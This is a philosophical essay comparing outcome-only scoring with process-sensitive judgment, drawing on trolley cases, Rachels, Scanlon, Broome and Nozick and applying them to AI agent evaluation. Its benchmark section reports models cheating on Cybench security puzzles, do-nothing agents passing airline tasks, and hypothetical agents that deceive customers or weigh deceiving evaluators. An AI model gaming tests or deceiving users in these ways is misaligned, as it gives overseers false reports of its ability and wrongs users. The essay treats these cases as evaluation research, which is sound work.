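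Goldman and Olsson defend reliabilism by arguing that knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief because it makes future true beliefs from the same reliable process more likely (as restated by Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*). Goldman and Olsson also illustrate when an extra probability adds value. Having $1,000 and a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of another $1,000 is better than having only the $1,000, because the second sum is separate from the first. A bank certificate for a lump of gold adds nothing to the gold's value, because the certificate and the metal represent the same wealth.

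Suppose a café is choosing between two espresso machines, and each has just made one excellent cup. The first machine makes good espresso 95% of the time and the second 50%. The two cups are equally good, as Zagzebski says, but the café can expect 950 good cups from the first machine's next 1,000 and only 500 from the second's.

Critics answer that a reliable source only indicates that more true beliefs are coming and doesn't make the present belief more valuable. They may be right about knowledge, but a predictive test depends on such indications. An evaluator can agree that the two airline refunds are equally good and still score the runs differently, because they support different predictions about the next customer. Her scores violate the realised version of the axiom, even though she places no value on the identity check itself.

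Goldman and Olsson's reply depends on four empirical assumptions, all of which matter for tests too. Similar problems have to come up again, the same method has to be available, the person has to use it again, and it has to be reliable in the new situations. The first assumption certainly holds for cancellation requests, which keep coming, but the other three are less safe for an AI agent. A company may deploy the agent with different tools, the agent may check identity in one conversation and not in the next, and a method that works with genuine customers may fail with strangers.

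### How much a pass proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, measures how much one result should change a prediction. Suppose an airline thinks that there is a 0.5 probability that an agent is able to handle its customers' requests reliably. An able agent passes a given test task with probability 0.9, and an agent that isn't able passes with probability 0.4. After a pass,

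P(able | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

After a failure, the probability falls to 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. With these numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because agents without the ability still pass quite often.

Now suppose the airline reads the transcripts and can tell two kinds of pass apart. In a sound pass, the agent used a method that would also work for other customers. In a lucky pass, it reached the right ending by a method that would often fail. The following numbers for 1,000 agents keep the pass rates at 0.9 and 0.4:

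| | Sound pass | Lucky pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able agents (500) | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Other agents (500) | 25 | 175 | 300 |
| Share that are able | 94% | 22% | 14% |

Of the 650 agents that pass, 450 are able, the same 69% as before. When passes are separated by route, 94% of agents with a sound pass are able, compared with 22% of those with a lucky one. A lucky pass is nearly as bad a sign as a failure, yet a final-state check gives it the same mark as a sound pass. An airline that had to follow the realised version could report 69% for every pass and be right on average, but that figure would be far too low for agents that passed soundly and far too high for those that passed by luck.

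Repeating the test helps if luck varies from run to run. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that the agent is able by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so five passes in a row raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.98. But repetition doesn't help if a bad method works every time in the test. When all the customers are genuine, the skipping agent passes as often as the checking agent, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many times the agent passes. If each agent always behaves the same way, a single transcript is enough to tell them apart.

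An agent's method helps show its ability only if the evaluator can judge whether the method is reliable. An evaluator who mistakes an unfamiliar but reliable method for luck will mark down an able agent. This happens when a test requires one particular order of tool calls.

### Passing without the ability

Some published tests contain tasks on which a pass is little evidence of ability. For example, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that reads the rules and refuses. An agent that tries to help may do worse than either, since it can change something by mistake.

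Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in outcome validity and seven in task validity. KernelBench, one of the ten, tests whether models can write code for graphics processors. Its test inputs weren't thorough enough, so it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

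A designer can fix both faults while still scoring only outcomes, without examining any agent's method. Adding one positive input to the tests exposes the program that always returns 0. In the airline test, a designer could pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules permit. An agent that does nothing would then pass the first and fail the second.

A test is harder to repair if its designers don't know in advance how an agent might pass without the ability being tested. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much such passes can inflate a score. The researchers gave 22 models from seven providers 23 challenges from Cybench, a set of security puzzles that an agent solves by finding a hidden string. They then audited every run for cheating, using a language model, a pattern-matching program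 and human reviewers.

In the baseline condition, which had no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). The audit found cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Excluding them lowered the pass rate to 26.1%. Earlier audits of Cybench had found much less cheating, in about 0.3% of logs in one audit and 3.4% of successful runs in another. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to the baseline, since other evaluations may already include instructions that discourage cheating.

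They also repeated the challenges with a plain instruction to solve them legitimately. Three models that had the same baseline score then looked quite different from one another (all numbers are out of 23):

| Model | Baseline passes | Baseline passes without cheating | Passes without cheating after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

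Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 baseline passes, and judging by its clean passes, it was the weakest of the three models. After the instruction, it solved 20 challenges without cheating, more than any other model in the study. Its cheated passes hadn't shown whether it could solve the puzzles. In the Bayes example, a lucky pass was a bad sign because able agents rarely passed that way. Opus 4.8 was able but often cheated anyway, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a cheated pass as almost equivalent to a failure.

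The average share of attempts that succeeded without cheating also rose, from 26.1% to 36.0% with the plain instruction and to 34.4% with a sterner one that threatened automatic failure. So subtracting the cheated passes from the baseline probably understated what the models could do. Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about four challenges. The rise from 8 to 20 is much larger than that, but GPT-5.5's rise from 15 to 17 may be due to chance.

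### Reading the logs

Dreadnode could separate the two kinds of pass only because it had a full record of each run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that all evaluators need such records. It defines a log as the agent's inputs, actions and outputs, including the grading. It distinguishes three conclusions that people draw from a high score: that the agent has the ability, that it will be useful in real work, and that it is safe to deploy.

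A pass may not support any of these. For example, software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. Failures can also hide important differences. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error fails just like one that deletes an entire branch of a project, though the deletion is more dangerous.

Logs can show that a score is too low as well as too high. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on one benchmark, and an overly strict marking rule that understated Opus 4.5's by 17% on another. They also examined logs from the τ-bench airline tasks, using a measure that counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the leading agents' results on this measure by nearly 50%. The logs also showed ways of failing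 that were not visible in the scores and would probably be catastrophic with real customers.

Reading the logs of passing runs is a way to find problems that nobody has thought of yet. Better tasks would have made the do-nothing agent fail, which partly supports the view that designers should write better tests instead. But somebody first had to think of running an agent that does nothing, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't anticipate every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable.

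Another objection is that outcomes are what ultimately matter. Kirgis and colleagues reply with the example of an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators before giving an honest answer. It produces the same outcome as an agent that never considers deception, but it may be less safe to deploy. This reply is convincing if the score is meant to predict what the agent will do next, but much less so for someone who only wants to know whether this customer got her refund.

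Log readers make mistakes too. In Dreadnode's trials, the language model that judged the transcripts did well on short ones but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. The average run had about 111, so the company added the pattern-matching program and the human reviewers. The accuracy an evaluator needs depends on the question. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, so the main risk is missing them. An estimate of how often agents pass without cheating is more sensitive to errors, because missed cases raise it and false accusations lower it.

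## When the means wrong someone

Two procedures with the same result can seem to deserve different scores even when luck plays no part. In the cases moral philosophers discuss most, everyone knows in advance how each procedure will end. Each leads to a single state with probability 1, so the realised and distribution versions of the axiom are equivalent here. If one procedure still deserves a lower score, the reason may be that it wrongs somebody.

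### One death and five survivors

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the case called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge over the track next to a large man, and can push him off. The trolley would kill the man, but his body would stop it before it reached the five. In both cases, one person dies and five live if the bystander acts. Many people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man.

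In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected judgments in ten languages from 70,000 people through the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars. They included only countries with at least 200 respondents. Everyone also judged a third case, Loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still hit them if the one person's body didn't stop it.

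| Case | What saves the five | Does the bystander push anyone? | Share who would sacrifice the one (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley leaves their track | No | 81% |
| Loop | One person's body stops the trolley | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | One person's body stops the trolley | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, Bago and colleagues compared Switch and Footbridge in 45 countries and in every one found more support for the sacrifice in Switch.

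Because each person judged all three cases, the averages imply that at least 30 people in 100 would divert the trolley but not push the man. Suppose they score doing nothing, which leaves five dead, as 0 in both cases. Then diverting must score above 0 and pushing below 0, although both end with one death, so these people can't satisfy the axiom if the state is just the number of dead. At least 32 in 100 would both divert and push, but they may not accept the axiom either, because the website asked only what the bystander should do. Someone can think pushing is right but still much worse than diverting.

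The cases also differ in more than one way. Going from Switch to Loop makes the one person's death a means of saving the five, and approval falls by 9 points. Going from Loop to Footbridge adds the push, and approval falls by another 21. So much of the gap may come from a reluctance to shove someone, which is hard to defend as a moral reason in itself. (Loop doesn't separate the two influences cleanly, because many people find it difficult to say whether the bystander intends the death there.)

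The respondents were volunteers. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. A representative sample would give better estimates of what people think, but it wouldn't show that they are right. Evidence about why people answer as they do can also weaken the case for trusting their answers. Awad and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. An answer that protects someone's reputation is weak evidence of what the bystander should do.

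Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found no evidence to support this inference. Even if it is correct, the shared process could be a universal bias, as outcome bias may be. Jiang and Harvey found the same preference for diverting over pushing in English and Chinese samples. The preference was no smaller when the trolley would only injure people, without lasting harm, so it doesn't depend on anyone dying.

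Philosophers have had more time to think about these cases, though they have also learned them from one another. A 2020 PhilPeople survey with more than 1,700 respondents found that 63% favoured diverting the trolley and 13% opposed it. In Footbridge, 22% favoured pushing and 56% opposed it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the bystander version famous, later decided that diverting the trolley is wrong too. In her argument, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself, which few people would do. Thomson argues that if he won't sacrifice himself, he can't sacrifice a stranger, just as he can't steal a wallet to give to charity. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such an extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons to reduce the number of deaths remain. If Thomson is right, diverting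 and pushing are both wrong and can get the same low score. Someone who would push the man can give both the same high score. The trolley cases count against the axiom only if the common view is correct that diverting is permissible and pushing isn't.

The trolley cases don't strictly test the axiom, because it compares procedures that begin in the same situation. An example by Frances Howard-Snyder comes closer. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. The victim's fate is therefore the same whether Franz goes to work or stays at home. An evaluator who records only that fate must give both choices the same score, though Howard-Snyder is surely right that Hans's availability does nothing to excuse Franz. This case is harder for the axiom than the trolley,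 because hardly anyone would defend what Franz did.

### Smith, Jones and the child in the bath

James Rachels's best-known pair of cases seems to favour the axiom. In 1973, the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop some treatments and let a patient die. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that this distinction has no moral importance in itself. In his first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second, Jones has the same incentive and the same plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. The boy drowns while Jones stands by, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

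Smith killed the child and Jones only let him die, but Rachels denies that Jones behaved any better. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could partly excuse himself by saying that he just stood there, which is a grotesque excuse. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, for doctors or anyone else, so the two men deserve the same verdict even though they reached the same result by different means.

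But Rachels also relies on the men's motives, saying that both acted for personal gain and had the same end in view. If a third cousin, who would also inherit, fell asleep in the next room and didn't hear the child slip, the final state would be the same, yet almost everyone would judge him less harshly than Jones. Rachels himself says that most killings seem worse than most cases of letting die because of differences in motive. His argument therefore removes the difference between killing and letting die as a reason for unequal scores, but leaves other possible reasons, such as motive.

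Two philosophers also question whether the two cases are as similar as they look. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith couldn't just let him die. Hill then imagines a man who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this worse than what either Smith or Jones did. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing the man would bring the child back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones.

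Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, accepts the verdict on Smith and Jones for the sake of argument but disputes the inference from this pair of cases to all others. The inference is valid if each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, because a factor that adds nothing in one pair then adds nothing anywhere. Kagan sees no reason to assume that factors add. They could multiply, and a factor multiplied by zero makes no difference, however important it is elsewhere. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives everyday cases in which value isn't additive, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

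One matched pair of cases can't settle whether killing is worse than letting die, because another pair can support the opposite conclusion. Kamm describes a trolley heading for five people, with another five on the side track. Five people die whatever the bystander does, but he clearly must not turn the trolley. By Rachels's method, this pair would prove that killing is worse than letting die, which contradicts what the method concludes from Smith and Jones.

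Warren Quinn's account of rights explains how both verdicts could be correct. He holds that the right not to be killed is harder to override than the right to be saved. Suppose a benefit above 2 can justify letting someone die, but only a benefit above 10 can justify killing. A benefit of 5 would then justify letting someone die but not killing. Smith and Jones can offer no benefit that counts, so neither man comes near his threshold, and both acts are entirely unjustified. Quinn adds that the blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard the right is to override. His example is the police, who need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter a home without permission. An unjustified break-in by police is still no less bad than one by an ordinary citizen, and perhaps worse.

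Kagan's point weakens the case for the axiom more than the case against it. The axiom covers every pair of procedures that end in the same state, so one pair that really deserves unequal scores is enough to refute it, while no single pair with equal scores can establish it.

### Rights and the use of people as means

A constraint is a rule that forbids an act even when breaking the rule would lead to a better result. Many constraints protect rights, which are claims that one person has on how others treat her. T. M. Scanlon begins his half of Scanlon and Dancy, in *Intention and Permissibility*, with three hospital cases in which one patient dies and five live:

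| Case | What the staff do to the one patient | What saves the five | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Shortage | Don't give him the medicine | The medicine | Permissible |
| Transplant | Give him a lethal injection | His organs | Impermissible |
| Drug/Transplant | Don't give him the medicine | His organs | Impermissible |

The difference between killing and letting die can't explain this pattern, because the verdicts differ between Drug Shortage and Drug/Transplant even though the staff treat the patient the same way in both. In the two impermissible cases, the five benefit from the patient's death. One test for this is whether the plan would still work if the one person had never been there. It would work even better in Drug Shortage and Switch, since nobody would die, but it would fail in Transplant and Footbridge, because the rescuers need his body.

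The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms that an agent foresees but doesn't intend. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, lists its four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not directly intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the direct cause of the good one, and the good must be large enough to excuse the bad. Loop is a problem for this doctrine because diverting the trolley helps only by hitting someone, yet it seems permissible to Scanlon and to most Moral Machine respondents.

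Scanlon thinks the doctrine misidentifies what makes such acts wrong. Suppose a commander plans a raid on a munitions factory that will also kill some civilians, and asks the prime minister whether it is permissible. It would be absurd for her to reply that it depends on whether he intends the civilian deaths or merely foresees them. She needs to know whether the factory is a legitimate target, whether he has taken care to limit the casualties, and whether they are proportionate. A raid that kills the same number of civilians just to demoralize the country is unjustified whatever the pilots intend, because civilians are not a military target. It is impermissible even if it would end the war as quickly.

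Scanlon's explanation of the transplant cases has the same structure. There are strong reasons not to kill a patient and strong reasons to give him the medicine he needs. Other people's need for medicine can sometimes outweigh the reasons to give it to him, but their need for his organs can't, because that would treat his body as a resource on which everyone has an equal claim. Scanlon admits that he has no full defence of this idea, and that the Loop case makes it hard to state the limit exactly.

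Rights also explain why consent matters. If a man on a bridge throws himself in front of the trolley to save five strangers, nobody has wronged him. One person dies and five live, as in Footbridge, so counting deaths can't distinguish his sacrifice from a murder.

### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, including children, because honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so his conduct has no moral worth. A second shopkeeper might charge the same price because he thinks cheating a child is wrong, and a child would get the same bread and the same change from either of them.

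In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means, two judgments that people often confuse. Permissibility depends on the reasons for and against the act, while meaning depends on the agent's own reasons for doing it. Scanlon bases blame on meaning. Both shopkeepers act permissibly, and the child has no complaint against either. But their acts differ in meaning, and if the child's mother learned why each was honest, she would have reason to trust only one of them.

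On this account, the shopkeepers must get the same score for permissibility, as the axiom requires. Transplant and Drug Shortage can get different scores, because the staff act differently in those cases and the patient has a complaint in only one of them.

Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility indirectly. They help predict what someone will do next. For example, the self-interested shopkeeper may well overcharge a customer who can't harm his reputation. Intentions can also mean that another person's trust is misplaced. If you tell a friend that you plan to run for office, and she secretly intends to run for the same post, it is wrong of her to let you go on talking. The basic wrong is that she lets you confide in her on a false assumption.

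Lillehammer doubts that every case works this way. He imagines telling your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent competition threw you out in the preliminary round. The remark is true, but he makes it only to humiliate you. That intention seems to make the remark wrong, and he finds it strained to look for a deeper explanation in control or lost opportunities. According to a discussion on a Pomona College site, Barbara Herman goes further and holds that intentions are usually essential to whether an action is right or wrong. She thinks people are obliged to have good motives. If she is right, the self-interested shopkeeper may fall short in what he does, and the axiom would fail even for him.

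### Wronging a user without intending to

It matters who is right about this for AI systems, because people disagree about whether they have intentions. Some reasons to score the same outcome differently apply whether or not they do.

Suppose an airline's rules let a customer choose between a refund and a voucher. In one run, an AI agent explains both options, and she takes the voucher because she flies every month. In another, the agent falsely tells her, without looking up the rules, that her ticket doesn't qualify for a refund. She takes the voucher, as she would have done anyway, and the database ends up the same as in the first run. The second run also leaves her with a false belief, but suppose the evaluator records the state a month later, when she would have forgotten either conversation.

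The customer still has a complaint about the second run. The choice was hers, and the agent led her to think she had none. She doesn't need a theory of machine minds for this, any more than the prime minister needs the commander's diary. An evaluator can establish her entitlement, the false statement and the missing lookup from the rules and the transcript.

Coercion works in the same way. If the agent writes that it will cancel the customer's return flight unless she accepts the voucher, she is under pressure whatever produced the sentence. A careless remark that any reasonable customer would read as a threat affects her choice much as a deliberate threat would. Her complaint still stands if the speaker didn't mean the remark as a threat but should have known she would take it as one.

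An agent can tell a user something false without wronging her. If the agent had looked up the rules and the airline's records were out of date, the fault would lie with whoever maintains the records. An evaluator can distinguish this case from the other by checking what information the agent had and whether it used it. If only moral agents can wrong people, and a program isn't one, the customer's complaint is against the company that put the program in charge of her booking. She was treated just as badly, so this changes who is responsible but gives no reason to raise the score.

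The test for using someone as a means also applies to machines, since it is about how a plan works. If a machine controls a railway switch, its plan either depends on the one person's body to stop the trolley or doesn't. But evaluators can't apply the doctrine of double effect until somebody has decided what the system intends. Lillehammer's humiliation case raises the same difficulty. If a chatbot mentions a user's failed audition in front of her friends, an evaluator can ask how a reasonable person would take the remark, but that may not capture the wrong Lillehammer has in mind.

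Suppose, in a case much like Kant's shopkeeper, that two systems send a customer the same honest messages, but one system's written reasoning includes a plan to gain her trust and sell her needless insurance later. On Scanlon's view, the two systems have treated her equally permissibly so far, and their scores for this conversation should be the same. An airline deciding which system to install should still care a lot about the plan, even if it has no view on whether the plan counts as an intention, because the plan may predict what the system will do to her next month.

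### What it costs to count the wrong as a bad result

A consequentialist can agree that the second airline run was worse and still keep the axiom by counting the deception as part of the outcome, a move called consequentialising the rule against deception. The final state is then "voucher issued, customer deceived".

The evaluator then has to decide how many points to deduct for the wrong. Suppose she deducts 5 points for each deception and adds 1 for each customer whose request the agent settles a day sooner. An agent that lies to one customer to settle six other requests a day sooner gains a point overall. If she raises the deduction to 1,000, the agent still gains a point when the lie speeds up 1,001 requests. The deceived customer could reasonably object that other people's shorter waits don't justify lying to her.

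An infinite deduction would stop these trades but create a worse problem. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of deceiving someone would have an expected score of minus infinity, the same as an agent that deceives half its customers, and both would score higher by saying nothing.

A fixed deduction of any size also makes the assumption that Kagan criticised, that a factor has the same weight in every setting. If a user asks a chatbot to play a bluffing game, its false statements don't wrong her. The evaluator can deduct points only for deception without consent, but is then using a theory of rights to decide what the outcome contains.

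The alternative is to keep the rule separate from the value. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, model norms as limits on which actions are acceptable and values as quantities to maximise within those limits. In state s, the system chooses the acceptable action a with the highest value v(s, a). The system then cannot choose to deceive the customer, and speed matters only in choosing between honest replies. They note that a designer can rewrite such a limit as a goal of minimising violations, but that the two forms are not equivalent in practice. But limits can exclude very good actions, and if two rules conflict, there may be no acceptable action left.

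Counting wrongs as bad results gives the wrong answer about Franz if everyone shares one ranking of outcomes. The outcome includes a murder by Franz if he goes to work and an equally cruel murder by Hans if he stays at home, so the two choices get the same score. To score Franz lower for going to work, a consequentialist needs the kind of personal ranking that let Abe keep his promise. An evaluator would need the same kind of ranking to score an AI system lower for deceiving a customer whom a rival's system would otherwise have deceived in the same way.

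## Fair procedures and histories that matter

A nursery has one place left, and two children, Ann and Ben, have equal claims to it. The head can give the place to Ann or toss a coin. If the coin comes up heads, Ann gets the place, and the register looks the same as if the head had chosen her. Neither method involves deceiving, threatening or using anyone, yet many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

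### One place and two equal claims

The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to criticise John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism. In 1955 Harsanyi had assumed that each person and society as a whole maximise expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose the place is worth 1 to either child, going without is worth 0, and both children have the same weight.

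| Method | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the place to Ann | Ann | Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ann | Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sums are equal, so on Harsanyi's view the head has no reason to toss a coin. The sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind expected utility, leads to the same conclusion. If the coin lands heads, both methods give the place to Ann. If it lands tails, they give it to different children, but the outcomes are equally good because the children's claims are equal. The toss is no better in either case, so the principle implies that it is no better overall.

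Diamond accepted this principle for a person's own choices, where he thought it reasonable to care only about final states. He rejected it for society's choices because he thought society also has an interest in how it chooses. Multiplying the expected utilities instead of adding them is one way to reflect his view. Giving the place to Ann then scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

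Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in private life, so the principle applies to society too. His defenders can add that a toss has ordinary benefits, such as making it harder for parents to bribe the head. If each child's family values a fair draw at 0.1, the toss totals 1.2 and ranks higher on Harsanyi's own sum. The dispute is therefore about a toss without such benefits. Diamond would still want the head to toss the coin even if she were honest and the parents never learned how she chose.

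### Why the mother doesn't toss again

Mark Machina, another economist, published a family version in 1989. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and she doesn't mind whether her daughter or her son gets it. But she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Suppose she tosses and the son loses. He argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, which is what she is now about to do. The loser could repeat this argument after every toss, and nobody would ever get the treat.

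Machina's mother would answer that the boy has had his chance. She is right to refuse, since tossing again whenever he lost the first toss would raise his chance to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But her answer depends on the past. The treat, the children and the options are the same after the toss as before it, so a V that covers only who gets the treat can't explain why she should toss once and then stop. Nor can the multiplication formula, because if she applied it afresh after each toss, she would always toss again. She would also be inconsistent under Hammond's condition on decision trees, unless "after a fair toss" is part of the consequence. Adding one bit to the state to record whether she has already tossed is enough to make her behaviour consistent.

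John Broome's account of fairness explains what that bit is for. In his sense, a claim is a reason for giving someone a good because it is owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When nobody can divide the good, equal chances are a substitute for equal shares. If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Ben's, she should have a chance of two thirds and he should have one third. (In practice, it is hard to say whether one family's claim is twice as strong as another's or only one and a half times.)

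Fairness in this sense can be achieved by giving the place to no one. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same quantity, even "none at all". Leaving the place empty would therefore be fairer than a coin toss, which gives it to only one child. But Broome treats fairness as one consideration among others, and the toss does much more good for a small loss of fairness, because the place isn't wasted.

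Broome keeps the sure-thing principle by counting unfairness as part of the outcome, which his rule for telling outcomes apart allows. "Ann has the place and Ben had an equal chance" is then better than "Ann has the place and Ben had no chance". The two methods no longer lead to the same outcome when the coin comes up heads, so the argument against the toss fails.

This also makes the axiom consistent with preferring the toss, but only by adding a fact about the past to the state. Once everyone has forgotten how the head chose, there may be no trace of it in the nursery. Anyone who thinks the toss was better in itself must reject the realised version of the axiom for snapshot states. They can still accept the distribution version, since the toss gives Ann a probability of 0.5 and the plain award gives her 1.

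Another example challenges the distribution version too. Suppose the nursery sends each tie to one of two officials, chosen at random. One always favours girls and the other always favours boys. Ann and Ben have the same equal chances as they would with a coin toss, so the distribution version requires the same score for the officials and the coin. If Ben loses, he could still object that he lost because the official was prejudiced against boys. Someone who accepts his objection cares about more than the chances.

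Suppose one version of an AI system breaks ties for the nursery's places with a random-number tool, and another picks the child who appears first on the list. Both will pass a check that an eligible child has the place. Over 1,000 two-child ties, the first version will choose the child at the top about 500 times and the second will do so every time, so an evaluator could find the difference by comparing many final states. For a single tie, she would have to read the log or run the system again on the same two applications. If the system chose Ann in 70 of 100 repeated runs, Ben's chance was probably nearer 30% than 50%, even if the system wrote that it had chosen fairly.

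### Two identical distributions

Robert Nozick made history central to judging whether whole societies are just. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes end-state principles, which judge a distribution by who has how much, from historical principles, which also take into account how people got what they have. Nozick pointed out that nobody judges whether prisoners' small share of wealth and comfort is just without asking what they did. In his theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature or received by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers how to correct past injustices.

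Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who gets 25 cents from the price of every ticket. A million fans pay to see him, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick used the example to argue that any fixed pattern of wealth will break down if people are free to trade.

A small change to the example gives two identical distributions with different histories. In the first, each fan willingly pays the 25 cents. In the second, admission is free and the player's agent secretly takes 25 cents from each fan's bank account. The fans see the same games in both cases, and everyone ends up with the same amount of money. A principle based only on holdings must therefore rate them as equally just. For Nozick, the second is unjust because theft doesn't transfer entitlement.

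Utilitarians have long replied that history matters only through incentives and expectations. Jeremy Bentham described property as nothing but a basis of expectation. If agents could take money from bank accounts, people would spend time guarding their savings and have less reason to earn any. On this view, a society should enforce rules against theft because they prevent this, but a past theft does not in itself make a distribution worse.

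People's attitudes to inequality depend on how they think it arose. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) reviews surveys in which people want more redistribution if they believe that circumstances beyond anyone's control cause poverty. Inequality is also associated with lower happiness in Europe but not in the United States, and the researchers who found this point to Europe's lower social mobility as an explanation. Nozick's supporters could take these findings as signs that people care about history. But a person who expects to become rich also has a selfish reason to oppose redistribution, so expectations may explain part of the pattern.

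To separate the two explanations, suppose the agent takes the money only once, nobody ever finds out, and no fan would miss 25 cents. Incentives and expectations are now the same in both cases. Many people will still think the fans are owed their money. A consistent utilitarian has to deny this, and can say that we are reluctant to agree because we have a habit of condemning theft, which is useful in nearly all other cases. That position is coherent, but it means that if a fan discovered the theft ten years later, the utilitarian would have to work out the effects of repaying her before deciding whether she should get her 25 cents.

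A snapshot state could also record who owns the money, as well as who has it. On Nozick's theory, people own things because of how they got them, so an ownership record is a short summary of the history, even though ownership sounds like a fact about the present. Adding this record makes the axiom compatible with his theory in the same way as adding the bit that marks a broken rule.

An AI system at the nursery could produce a similar pair of cases. One family has a morning place and another has an afternoon place. In one run, the system asks both families whether they would like to swap, and they agree. In another, it swaps the places without asking, and both families happen to prefer their new times. The registers are the same after both runs. A designer who wants only the first run to pass can easily add a field for consent. Doing so corrects a description that left out something she needed,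 but she also concedes that she cares partly about how the outcome came about.

### The same offer with different alternatives

Experimental economists have measured how much people care how an offer came about. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept any offer above zero.

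Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used a small version of the game in which the proposer had only two options. One was always 8/2 (8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder). The other was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or, in a fourth game, another 8/2, which left the proposer no real choice. Forty-five pairs played, and the responders had to decide in advance what they would do with each possible offer.

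In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) repeated the games with 50 psychology students. A computer made the offers, but the students believed they came from other participants. In a second experiment, with 45 responders, the proposer had no control over the offer, so nobody could read an intention into it. The table gives the share of responders who rejected the 8/2 offer in each game.

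| Alternative to 8/2 | Falk and colleagues | Güney and Newell, apparent choice by a proposer | Güney and Newell, no intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% (20 of 45) | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 26.7% (12 of 45) | 42% | 33% |
| 8/2 | 17.8% (8 of 45) | 14% | 22% |
| 10/0 | 8.9% (4 of 45) | 18% | 15% |

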